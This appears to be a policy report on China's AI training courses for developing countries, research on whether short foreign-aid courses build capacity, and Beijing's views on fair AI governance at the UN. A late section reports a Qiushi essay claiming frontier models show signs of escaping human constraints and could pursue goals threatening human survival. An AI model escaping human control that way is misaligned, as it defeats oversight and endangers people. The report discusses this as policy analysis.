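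These workshops are partly diplomacy. At Tsinghua, the opening speakers included a Chinese vice-minister and Zambia's ambassador to the UN, and a UN under-secretary-general sent a video message. In October 2025, participants heard expert lectures, visited robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, and took part in cultural activities, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Six days of this can help a diplomat follow a negotiation about AI, but a course for engineers is a different kind of training, and China would count a place on either in the same way.

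The total number of people trained is uncertain. Fu Cong gave a figure of nearly 200 in May 2026, but based on *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026), this seems to cover four open meetings as well as the three workshops. Fu credited all these events to the Group of Friends, but China and Zambia launched that group only in December 2024, three months after the first workshop. He also said that regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific would follow, in cooperation with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

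The workshops also count towards China's earlier target of ten AI courses by the end of 2025. Wang Yi announced that target in a September 2024 speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, after the Shanghai workshop had finished, so only the two workshops held in 2025 clearly count. In October 2025 an Egyptian diplomat, Ahmed Saleh, praised China's efficiency in holding three workshops since July 2024. China then had ten weeks left and, counting only the two 2025 workshops, was eight courses short of its target.

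Other events may make up the difference:

- In June 2025 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, held a course on AI development and regulation for participants from several countries, as China Daily (2025) reported.
- In the same year an "Advanced Training on Digital Economy Innovation and Development" took its participants to a forum in the port city of Quanzhou, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).
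- A "Global South AI Workshop" on vocational education also began in 2025, a Fudan researcher wrote for the World Internet Conference (2026).

That would make five, if all three qualify. China planned more than 2,000 aid courses for 2025, so it may well have held another five on AI that went unnoticed abroad. The published accounts do not show whether it met the target.

The most likely place to find an answer is the progress report on the 2024 plan, which China released in October 2026 at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. A Xinhua article of 26 October describes the report as a systematic review of two years of results, experience and "vivid cases", but doesn't say how many courses were held or how many people were trained. The English version, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (People's Daily, 2026), leaves out this description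 too. Asked about the report, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had kept its promises. The ten courses were the easiest promise to check, but he doesn't mention them in either account.

The same Fudan researcher wrote for the World Internet Conference that since the start of 2026 China had launched more AI courses for South-East Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, but again did not say how many.

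### Money, selection and counting

China has not published a budget for either promise. In 2025 it set up a "Digital Capacity-Building Fund" to support Digital South, within a larger fund for development cooperation, according to CGAIG's *Interview by People's Daily Overseas Edition* (2026). CGAIG does not give the size of the fund or the share meant for training. Xi named no sum for the 5,000 places, and the course files list no prices. Nobody outside the Chinese government can therefore work out what a place costs, or whether spending the money on computing power would have done more good.

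For the courses in the Chilean files, the limits on applicants' age, rank, health and language are public, but the rules for choosing among applicants are not. The files do not show how many places Chile can expect, who picks the trainees, or whether women or poorer countries have priority. Other Chinese programmes recruit more openly. C Star, a scheme for young African entrepreneurs funded by the China Merchants Foundation, takes applications from the general public, its manager told People's Daily in the same interview. It had involved more than 1,500 people from 27 countries by the end of 2025. That is more than Xi's promise would reach in a year, although AI is only one of C Star's 15 sectors.

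Completion figures exist for Chinese training as a whole and for some organisers, such as the totals from Wang Yi and CIFAL Shanghai. China has published no running total for the 200 programmes or the 5,000 places. Reports of single events can't be combined into one, because some give the number of people and others the number of countries.

The Peking University workshop is the only event that the Foreign Ministry has publicly counted towards the 5,000 places. If each of the 37 countries sent one or two people, the workshop filled about 1 per cent of the places. To fill them all by July 2031, China would have to start a course for 25 people roughly every nine days.

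## Do short courses of this kind build lasting capacity?

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of China's AI courses, the first of which took place only in September 2024. The best evidence comes from the courses on farming, journalism, government and other subjects that China has run for foreigners for decades. Participants usually come home thinking well of China, and some bring back a useful skill. Hardly anyone has studied whether the courses make officials better at regulating.

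### Technical skill

*Chinese Training Courses for African Officials* (Tugendhat, 2014), a brief for the China Africa Research Initiative at Johns Hopkins University, reports interviews with 29 civil servants from Ghana and Zimbabwe who had attended Chinese courses on agriculture. Nine gave examples of applying the lessons directly at work. Two were still testing what they had learned on small plots. The other 18 could not apply the lessons, although five had passed something on to colleagues.

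Many of the 18 had no money or equipment at home to apply the lessons. Others had taken the wrong course, like the official who studied tea growing but worked in a part of Ghana where tea cannot grow. Tugendhat found no sign that either government had a strategy for what it wanted from the courses.

The biggest success was a Zimbabwean specialist in root crops who spent two months on a course about processing sugarcane and cassava. She went home and won a UN grant for a pilot project on cassava, and her ministry then took over the funding. Her course was several times longer than most of China's AI courses, but she still needed outside money to use what she had learned.

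The study is small, covers one subject and relies on participants' own reports. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the true share who could apply their lessons might be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. AI courses could do better or worse than farming courses. An official can try out a chatbot without land or farm machinery, but a ministry needs usable data and computing power for anything more ambitious.

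A survey by a research institute under China's Commerce Ministry was much more favourable. It questioned more than 1,400 participants from 32 countries and regions, Zhou reported. About 76 per cent believed the training had significantly improved their knowledge or skills, and 75 per cent found the experience highly applicable at home. But Tugendhat asked for examples of applying the training, which are harder to give than a favourable rating. People also tend to be polite about a free trip they have just taken, and the ministry has a stake in the result because it has run many of these courses.

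### What success stories can show

Chinese agencies mostly describe results through individual cases. Li Ming, the aid agency's spokesman, told Zhou about a Rwandan who learned to grow mushrooms on a special grass, started a company at home and helped lift more than 50,000 farmers out of poverty. An Iraqi brought back a method for stopping drifting sand, and an Afghan used emergency-response training to prevent an explosion in Kabul.

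A smaller case is the most instructive for AI. Joseph Njane, who trains staff for a Kenyan railway, spent three weeks in China in 2019 and took an online course three years later. He then put the course materials online, where any of his colleagues can read them. This worked because Njane's job was already to teach and the subject was his employer's daily business.

Such cases show that a course can lead to something useful, and sometimes how, but not how often. China says it has trained more than 500,000 people, and a group that large would include some people with impressive careers even if the courses had taught them nothing. The cases also do not show what would have happened without the training. The Rwandan may have had land, savings or Chinese partners that mattered more than the course.

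Reports on Digital South, the initiative behind the promise of 200 programmes, don't show whether short courses build lasting capacity. Xinhua's *GDI-themed youth event held in Bangkok to advance Digital South cooperation* (2026) describes a workshop, a round table, a donated classroom and a Thai official's praise, but gives no measured results.

Yao Xu, the Fudan scholar who lectured on the AI course in Shanghai in April 2026, warned in People's Daily's *Cultivating Digital Capacity, Sharing Development Benefits* (2026) that digital projects risk "strong training but weak implementation". He said some training is never used outside the classroom because it lacks funding, mentors, links to industry and a setting in which to apply it. People with new skills may also move away. Yao called for long-term monitoring and for partner countries to help evaluate the projects.

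### What other donors have found

The World Bank has had the same trouble. Its Independent Evaluation Group examined the Bank's courses in *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008). The group ran surveys in six countries and field studies in four more, according to *Training for nothing* (2008), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank. Most of the training taught participants something, but only about half of it substantially changed how people worked or improved their country's capacity. Participants had little incentive to use what they had learned, and the Bank did not check results adequately.

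According to an excerpt published by The Communication Initiative, the same evaluation found that training attached to a Bank project did better than courses from the World Bank Institute, the Bank's teaching arm. Most of the Chinese AI courses described so far look more like the Institute's courses because they stand alone. The finding supports the Group of 77's demand to go beyond isolated training.

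Japan offers the closest comparison. In *An Empirical Study of the Conditions for Successful Knowledge Transfer*, Mikami and Furukawa (2014) studied information technology courses that Japan's aid agency, JICA, ran for foreign officials. They analysed monitoring records and emailed former participants. Trainees who exchanged messages with their home office during the course were more likely to change how the office worked afterwards, even if it had not been quick to absorb new ideas before. This may be partly because keener offices both wrote more often and changed more readily. Still, asking trainees to keep in touch with their office would take little effort. The Wuhan programme does not require trainees to consult their ministries.

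Mikami and Furukawa also cite warnings from earlier research. Some governments use course places to reward political clients or to get rivals out of the office. In Eritrea, many civil servants who had trained abroad with World Bank money left for private companies, charities or other countries.

They also describe successes. The Philippine statistics office has been sending staff on Japanese courses since the 1970s, and about 300 of its 3,000 employees have attended one. The office now runs its own courses for officials from countries such as Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. But it took decades to train that many people in one office, and Xi's promise provides an average of only about 38 AI places for a whole country.

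### The ability to regulate

None of this research tests whether an official who attended a Chinese course later wrote a better rule or spotted a faulty product. The closest evidence comes from Maria Repnikova, a political scientist who read Chinese course materials and interviewed Ethiopian officials and journalists.

In an interview in *Does China actively promote its way of governing* (Weiss, 2021), Repnikova said some Ethiopian civil servants had adopted Chinese teaching techniques, but what Ethiopia's governance academies taught still came more from the West than from China. Many participants found the trips entertaining but struggled to recall specific lessons. That is a poor sign for AI regulation, because an official who wants to question a vendor's safety claims has to remember what to ask for. The official also needs the legal power to demand an answer, and a course can't provide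 that power.

Repnikova did not tell Weiss how many people she interviewed, and Ethiopia is only one country. A longer course focused on regulation might do better.

### Ties with China

All 29 of Tugendhat's trainees held very positive views of China, and some said the course had changed their low opinion of Chinese technology. Repnikova found that short courses did more for China's image than its state media, its Confucius Institutes (which teach Chinese language and culture) or longer educational exchanges. Her interviewees admired China but did not necessarily trust it, and they still worried about its investments and its unequal relationship with their country.

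Courses can also create financial ties. Emeka Umejei, a Nigerian media scholar, interviewed journalists in 14 African countries. Some had gone to China expecting to learn about journalism but mostly received hospitality. Umejei told Parete, in *We Thought We Were Going to Learn About Journalism*, that a journalist can save enough from such a trip to buy a car or build a house. Afterwards the Chinese embassy sends its talking points to former trainees in a WhatsApp group. Umejei said the group works "like a leash", because members who criticise China risk missing the next trip. He gave no figures for how many censor themselves, and officials on AI courses may not face the same pressure.

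There is less evidence on purchases. Nine of Tugendhat's 29 trainees had encountered some kind of sales effort, such as an offer of consultancy or seeds to test at home, but he did not report whether their governments bought anything. Jing Guoqing, a railway professor in Beijing, told Zhou that people who know Chinese standards trust Chinese companies more, which helps China promote its technology abroad.

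The correlation is stronger for military training. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), six African countries that sent many officers to Chinese academies bought 90 per cent of their arsenals from China between 2000 and 2018. USIP attributes this partly to the training. That may be right, but former liberation movements with close ties to Beijing govern four of the six, and those ties could explain both the training and the arms purchases. Chinese arms may also have been cheaper.

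The evidence that training wins votes at the UN is weaker still. Benabdallah (2020), in *Power or Influence?*, a study of the Chinese Communist Party's courses for African politicians, notes that 57 countries, at least 25 of them African, backed China's security law for Hong Kong at the UN Human Rights Council in 2020. She does not argue that training caused this, and instead studies how the courses build networks, spread ideas and advertise Chinese technology. The countries' support for the law is not good evidence that training wins votes, because many of their governments also had Chinese loans and trade to protect.

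### Do the courses mainly spread China's model of governance?

The Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* makes the fullest case that short courses of this kind build lasting capacity. It draws on 1,691 Commerce Ministry files describing 795 courses from 2021 and 2022, which presumably took place online because of the pandemic. It classes 25 per cent of the courses as "clearly authoritarian", for example because they taught state control of the media, and another 10 per cent as "potentially authoritarian". Even courses on beekeeping began with the Communist Party's latest guiding principles.

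These files are good evidence of what China planned to teach, but they don't include the lectures. The categories are the author's own, and the Atlantic Council says it did not examine whether the courses worked. By its count, nearly two-thirds of the courses belonged to neither authoritarian category. It describes two courses in detail, one on ports with 15 topics and one on satellite navigation with ten. In each, at least two or three topics were unrelated to the subject and praised China's development or its handling of the pandemic. The Wuhan course has a similar mix. Politics is therefore a regular part of the courses, but it goes too far to say they are mainly political.

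Repnikova's reading of the materials was milder than the Atlantic Council's. In the materials she saw, lecturers presented Communist Party rule as right for China and encouraged visitors to find their own path. Much of the teaching for journalists and civil servants was technical, and some of it drew on American business-school books. Both readings may be right, because she and the Atlantic Council looked at different courses.

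The usual reply is that participants choose what to adopt. Evidence from a party school in Tanzania, which serves the ruling parties of six southern African countries, supports this. For *China in the Classroom of an African Cadre School*, Wurl (2026) interviewed participants and administrators during five weeks of fieldwork in 2023. She found that the African parties had approached the Chinese Communist Party with the idea for the school. They develop most of the curriculum, choose who attends and pay about $700 per participant. China gave $40 million for the buildings. Its ruling party sends speakers and wrote about a fifth of the articles she counted in the school's magazine. She could not yet trace any effect on policy.

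The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it isn't very reassuring, because the people choosing are governments and ruling parties, and what suits them may not suit the public. Benabdallah recounts media reports that a South Sudanese politician, Anthony Kpandu, saw surveillance drones on a party visit to China and ordered some when he got home. He didn't have to be converted to one-party rule first. Courses probably help governments pursue their existing goals more often than they change those goals. The same lesson on AI in smart cities could therefore improve traffic in one country and help the police follow dissidents in another.

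### What a good evaluation would measure

Judging whether short courses build lasting capacity first requires a public record of who attended what. In *China's Foreign Police Training*, Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) compiled records of 863 training events for 138 countries between 2000 and 2025, but found far fewer documented trainees than China had promised. One of those promises, made in 2023, was for 5,000 places in security training over five years, the same number and period as Xi's promise on AI. The researchers could not tell whether China had fallen behind or had stopped publicising some of the courses.

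Attendance is only the start. Mikami and Furukawa trace the effects of a course from what trainees feel and know, through their careers and their organisations, to the country as a whole. Most of the Chinese evidence stops at feelings. An evaluation of the AI courses would have to go further and measure each outcome separately:

- For technical skill, trainees would do the same practical task before the course, after it and a year later.
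- For regulation, independent experts would judge the rules and purchasing documents that trainees' ministries produce, without knowing which ministries had sent someone.
- For ties with China, evaluators would record trainees' opinions before and after the course, and whether their ministries later bought from the companies they had visited.

An evaluation would also need a comparison group, because ministries may send their most promising people, who would have done well anyway. If more qualified officials apply than there are places, the organisers could draw lots and follow both those who get a place and those who don't. A single course of 25 people is too small for this, but 5,000 places would be plenty.

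Some follow-up with former trainees is already routine elsewhere. JICA's *2011 年度 課題別研修事後評価調査・現況調査 報告書* (2012) describes field studies and a questionnaire for all former trainees three years after their course. Most of the Chinese courses in the Atlantic Council's files required participants to write a report beforehand on how their country was handling the subject. As a simpler first step, the organisers could ask for another report a year after the course.

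## What does Beijing mean by fair AI governance?

Chinese officials who call for fair AI governance mostly mean fairness between states. They want every country to have the same right to AI, a say over the rules and the freedom to choose its own technology. They talk much less about fairness to people whose government uses AI on them, which is human-rights advocates' main objection.

### Equal rights for states

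Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, set out Beijing's position in September 2025 at the New York meeting that launched the Dialogue. His speech, published by the ministry as *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), listed five principles, starting with "sovereign equality". He said that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength and wealth", have a right to develop AI and should take part in decisions and benefit from the results as equals. The ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), shortens this to "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits".

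Equal participation is easy to offer because every UN member can already attend the Dialogue. Equal decision-making is harder because companies make many of the important decisions. Equal benefits would require a huge transfer of money, computing power and skills, and Ma proposed nothing on that scale. In practice, China is asking for equal rights now and leaving equal benefits for later.

In Geneva, Li Lecheng said "social system" instead of Ma's word, "wealth". Ma's wording is more useful to a poor country, but Li's also protects one-party states from exclusion on political grounds. Both suit China, which calls itself a developing country and doesn't want other governments to hold its political system against it.

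### Digital sovereignty

Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, China submitted *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) to a new UN forum on cybersecurity in New York. In it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that countries should respect each other's digital sovereignty. The ministry said each country has the right to choose its own path in developing AI and, as Jia Guide had already argued in Geneva, its own "AI technologies, products, and services" without having to take sides.

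In its announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presented digital sovereignty as an important addition to China's older principle of cyber sovereignty. The idea was only partly new, since in 2023 the ministry had already asked states to respect each other's right to choose their own paths of digital development. The 2026 paper extends that right to products and services, which makes it more useful in a trade dispute. A government that wants to buy Chinese AI can cite the principle when Washington objects, though in theory it equally protects a government that prefers American models.

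Some Chinese scholars describe the idea in harsher terms. The abstract of *Global Digital Sovereignty Game* treats digital sovereignty as a contest to control data, algorithms and infrastructure, and advises China to increase its digital power. Another article, *数字主权与全球数字治理*, recommends that China keep the concept defensive, because misusing it could lead to excessive regulation and speed up the West's "digital decoupling" from China.

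Experts quoted in China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) argued that digital sovereignty can help bridge the AI divide. Sovereignty could help a little, if it stopped a powerful country from cutting a weaker one off from a supplier. But the right to choose a supplier does not give a ministry the expertise to choose well. If nobody there can compare two models, the ministry will probably take the cheaper one or the one whose vendor sent a salesman.

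Lebanon's minister for technology and AI offered a more demanding definition of sovereignty in Geneva. The minister called it "capability and choice", including the ability to understand the technology a country adopts, govern its data and secure its systems (United Nations transcript). A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, made the same point using the example of a health ministry that runs a diagnostic model. If the model and the cloud are both foreign, the speaker said, donors have paid for "access, not capability". China's courses could build such capability, but their programmes show little sign of teaching officials to compare products.

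### The UN, export controls and safety

Ma called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. In its position paper, China opposes private companies taking over from states, "small-circle governance" replacing international governance, and any country imposing its rules on others. It says other groups may participate, but governments should lead. A UN process led by governments would favour China, because developing countries often negotiate alongside it and have a majority in the General Assembly. It would also address a real problem, since no electorate chose the companies that make most AI models.

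China also objects to unilateral economic measures, above all American limits on sales of advanced chips. Ma urged countries to "resist the overstretching of the national security concept". In its position paper, the ministry asked them to keep supply chains open and avoid "exclusionary arrangements". *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more direct essay under the byline Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly issuing unilateral export controls and splitting the AI supply chain.

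Xiao Qian, who helps run an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, was more even-handed. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) named both export controls on chips and rules that require companies to keep data inside a country as barriers that create new divides. China has strict data rules of this kind, which would also be unfair if such barriers are unfair in themselves.

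China's standard position is that AI safety should go together with development. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, calls for giving "equal weight to development and security" (发展和安全并重). The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so the phrase can cover a faulty medical model, a cyberattack or a threat to the government. China had already used nearly the same words about cyberspace, in a statement quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

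### How closely the Group of Friends matched China

In the Geneva plenary, Zambia's ambassador, Eunice Luambia, read a statement for the Group of Friends. Much of it resembled Chinese texts.

| Subject | Group of Friends, 6 July 2026 | Chinese wording | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to AI | "equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI" | "equal right to develop and benefit from AI" (Li) | Close |
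| Free choice | paths "suited to their national conditions" | choice "in light of their respective national conditions" (position paper) | Close |
| Supply chains | safeguard their stability | keep them "open, secure and stable" (position paper) | Close |
| Open models | encourage open software and models | open-source AI as a "shared asset" (Li) | Close |
| Role of the UN | "central coordinating role" in development cooperation | "main channel" in AI governance (Ma) | Partial |
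| Economic measures | refrain from unilateral ones that break international law | no "over-securitization" (position paper) | Same aim, different words |
| Safety testing | share risk-assessment tools and test data | global standards for testing large models (position paper) | Partial |
| Financing | "innovative voluntary financing options" | nothing in Li's or Jia's speech | None |

As co-chair, China can be expected to influence the Group's statement, so the overlap is not surprising. It does not show that China wrote the statement, and some of the wording is older than both texts. The sentence on economic measures closely follows the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which all member states adopted in 2015. That sentence condemns only measures that break international law, and the United States maintains that its chip controls are lawful.

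The Group went further than China on practical help. It wanted support for data centres, computing facilities and fast networks, with money and technology going where the need was greatest. It also said AI models should be "transparent, accountable, and unbiased". The Group addressed these demands to the whole world, so China could endorse them without paying for any.

The Group said that AI developers and suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, "particularly in the areas of data and information security". This is a sensible demand for a small country facing a large American or Chinese company, but it would also require companies to obey a law that bars chatbots from discussing the political opposition.

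Uruguay spoke just before Luambia, on behalf of a larger bloc, the Group of 77 and China, and put more emphasis on resources. Its diplomat, Gabriela González, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for institutions, financing and the transfer of technology. She also wanted developing countries to have "policy space", meaning room to set their own policies, but did not mention sovereignty or unilateral measures. She had shortened her speech, so the full text may be closer to China's position.

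### Fairness to persons

Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, presented the main alternative to Li's view two speakers later. He spoke partly for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that Switzerland chaired in 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* puts the coalition's membership at 41 countries. Rösti said that AI governance must be based on human rights and international law, and warned that AI could enable arbitrary surveillance, spread misinformation and weaken democratic institutions.

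The Coalition's joint statement for Geneva was more specific. According to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*, the statement asked for human-rights impact assessments, human oversight, privacy protection, independent scrutiny of AI systems, and a way for people to complain and have wrongs put right.

A city's purchase of facial recognition cameras could easily meet China's standard of fairness but fail the Coalition's. By China's standard, the purchase is fair if the government chose the system freely and no foreign power blocked it. The Coalition would ask whether anyone had checked how often the cameras misidentify people, who can see the recordings, and what someone can do after a wrongful arrest.

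The two sides also use the word "inclusive" differently. When Ma spoke of representation, he meant developing countries. The Coalition wants a meaningful role for developing countries too, but also for civil society, affected communities, women and girls, and people with disabilities. Under China's approach, a government speaks for all of these people, which works poorly for anyone whose complaint is about that government.

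Qing Yuan attributes the disagreement to values, arguing in the *Qiushi* essay that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries hold that individual and public interests belong together and care more about a right to fair development. The speeches by Uruguay and Zambia partly support this, but it is wrong as a description of all developing countries. Botswana's minister asked in Geneva for safeguards that uphold human rights, and Guatemala's representative listed human rights among the things AI governance should combine. Ghana helped present an earlier Coalition statement on AI in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights*. The Global South Alliance was one of five civil-society coalitions behind Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which also calls for rights-based governance.

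Support for the Coalition's view is also limited. Only 24 countries had formally endorsed its 2025 statement when ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* reported on it. Governments can also endorse "human rights" without committing themselves to much. Qatar's minister called respect for them "a fundamental principle" in Geneva, and even Xinhua listed protecting human rights among the points that governments, companies and academics had agreed on there. Support for the Coalition's specific demands, such as independent scrutiny and a right to remedy, is a better test of a government's commitment.

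### Does sovereign choice protect censors?

Critics can base their objection on China's own definition of the older principle, cyber sovereignty. In a paper for a UN working group, which CCDCOE dates to December 2021, China claimed supreme authority over the networks, people and organisations, online conduct, data and information on its territory. According to the paper, a state may choose its own internet policy and way of governing "without any outside interference" (不受任何外来干涉). It may also pass laws to protect national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens, which leaves the state to decide which rights are lawful.

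Digital sovereignty extends this authority to AI. If a government has the final say over information and outsiders may not interfere, foreign criticism of a censored chatbot also counts as interference. The position paper lists non-interference among the principles all countries should observe. The Freedom Online Coalition warned of existing abuse in its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), saying that AI systems "are used systematically to suppress dissent".

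A small example from China shows how the two ideas of fairness can conflict. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, about who will control advanced AI. Liu argued that everyone should have open, cheap access to the most capable AI, which is close to what Li had said in Geneva. But when Liu began to describe a future communist society, the post broke off with a remark that it might not get past the censors.

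Wanting control over one's technology is not a sign of authoritarian aims. Democracies also talk about digital sovereignty. In Geneva, Portugal's minister used the term for a large data-centre project shared with Spain, and described a Portuguese-language model as a form of sovereignty. China's version should worry people because it has no obvious limit. The position paper lists things states must not do to each other, such as attacking power grids or forcing allies to take sides, but has no comparable list of things they must not do to their citizens.

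China's best reply is that rules written by a few rich states are also unfair. In the *Qiushi* essay, Qing Yuan says developing countries can rarely set the agenda, are absent when others write technical standards, and then have to adapt to them. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of AI venture capital.

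By the Scientific Panel's count, China alone produced about a third of the world's notable models in 2025, so rich countries could not have made 87 per cent of that year's models. The World Bank's figure probably covers a longer period or uses another definition. Citing the percentages this way also makes China look like one of the countries left behind.

The complaint is still sound, because a country that had no part in writing a rule has good reason to distrust it, particularly if companies from the countries that wrote it will profit. But the complaint is about who makes the rules, so it doesn't answer the objection to what the rules allow. An equal vote would be fairer to Botswana, but it would not by itself protect a journalist there or anywhere else. Human rights is also not simply a demand by rich countries in this case, since China joined the consensus on the resolution that created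 the Dialogue, and human rights was one of the four themes in Geneva.

Kenya and Costa Rica suggested a middle position. Kenya's minister said interoperability between national rules was "not uniformity" but a common baseline for safety. Costa Rica's minister said interoperability must not oblige all countries to adopt the same laws or institutions. China could accept that much, since Qing Yuan also rejects a single regulatory template. It would be harder to agree on whether the baseline should include any protection for citizens against their own state.

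### How much room is left for safety?

Li's third proposal in Geneva put safety beside development but left global rules to "broad international consensus", which is slow to reach and easy to block. The position paper is more specific, proposing global standards and a system for testing large models and rating their risks. If China is serious about this, it will have to let others see how Chinese models perform, or at least agree on how to test them. Sharing test data, as the Group of Friends calls for, would help. The group's statement, however, starts from the premise that AI "is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology", which is presumably either a goal or an interpreting or transcription error.

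By September the Chinese government was discussing AI risks more openly, though mostly different ones from those in American headlines. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, the essay's top concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage, and it did not mention human extinction. "Safety" in this sense can justify more control over speech. A government could weigh development and security equally and still neglect the danger that worries many AI researchers most, which is losing control of AI systems.

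Official thinking took some account of that danger. In a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) noted that a Chinese AI safety framework warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in the technology. The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November then went much further. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), usually understood as AI rapidly improving itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

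According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives two reasons for caution: some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy. The language was probably deliberate, though, because *Qiushi*'s website kept the sentence about human survival when it ran an extract on the challenges of AI governance eleven days later.

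The essay's remedies are weaker than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines", warning and emergency systems, and AI that always stays under human control, but does not say where the red lines should be. Qing Yuan admits that negotiations on a single technical standard can take years and that the UN finds it hard to coordinate the world's efforts, then advises countries to begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals, but an odd place to start for someone who thinks AI could threaten human survival.

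The essay is also in some tension with China's enthusiasm for open models. It describes criminals using open-source tools to mass-produce false content, and says flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. But it attributes much of that harm to governments' incompatible rules for reporting flaws, and still recommends sharing safety tools as open source.

China could take the dangers of AI seriously without accepting the American answer to them. Rao reports that Beijing rejected US calls to slow development, and Thorbecke describes a suspicion in Beijing that such calls are meant to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, since a pause would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead. Yet in January 2026 *People's Daily* had printed a dialogue (彭 and 曾 2026) in which Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would be better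 to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush humanity into disaster.

Zeng also called for an efficient international body with the power to carry out its decisions. Such a body would be hard to reconcile with China's idea of sovereignty. Qing Yuan accepts that AI risks cross borders and that no country can contain them alone, but also insists that each state may choose its own way of governing AI. A country could use that freedom to let a company train a dangerous model, even if every other country considered this reckless. To prevent this, governments would need to agree on limits that apply even to a state that objects. Neither Ma's speech nor the position paper proposes such limits on AI development.

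## How does the promise fit Beijing's wider AI diplomacy?

China has founded an international AI organisation, though a much milder one than Zeng had in mind. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai and has 38 founding members, but no obvious power to direct them. It follows three years of Chinese initiatives, resolutions and plans on AI, most of which China launched at the UN or presented as support for it. Training has been part of that effort since 2024.

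### From the UN to Shanghai

Xi Jinping's first step was the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles issued in October 2023. In it, China said it supported discussing an international body for AI governance within the UN framework, a position that has since become awkward. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, recall the statement in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*.

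In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China supported. In July it adopted a Chinese one, resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The Chinese resolution had 143 co-sponsors, and the United States supported it, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. Fu Cong called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general".

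Resolution 78/311, which China proposed and no country opposed, urged the UN system to do more to build AI capacity. It does not bind governments, but Chinese officials have cited it regularly since its adoption.

On 25 September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at UN headquarters in New York. The plan has five goals and ten actions for China to take. China offered to build AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing countries, help create data in more languages, and share its methods for testing and certifying AI. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended the announcement.

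The ten actions vary in how firmly they commit China. On most subjects China is only "ready to" cooperate, which leaves the next step to others. Training is the only subject on which the plan commits the Chinese government to what it "will" do, which is to hold courses and run ten workshops by the end of 2025. Those workshops are also the only item with both a number and a deadline. Beijing can deliver training without waiting for a partner to find money, land or electricity, which may be why it keeps coming up in Chinese speeches.

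Wang also proposed the Group of Friends, which China and Zambia launched at the UN that December. Such groups are common at the UN and are informal coalitions of states with an interest in one subject. They have no treaty or compulsory dues, so a government can join without giving much up. This one has given China's workshops a multilateral label and allowed Zambia's ambassador to present positions close to China's to the Geneva plenary on the group's behalf.

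At WAIC on 26 July 2025 China published a broader document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), with 13 points meant for everyone, not just China. In the twelfth, China encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing ones through joint laboratories, training, shared data and events that match suppliers with buyers. The United States is the only other country with a comparable AI industry, so this was partly a challenge to Washington. In the eleventh, China backs the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later, and calls for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance.

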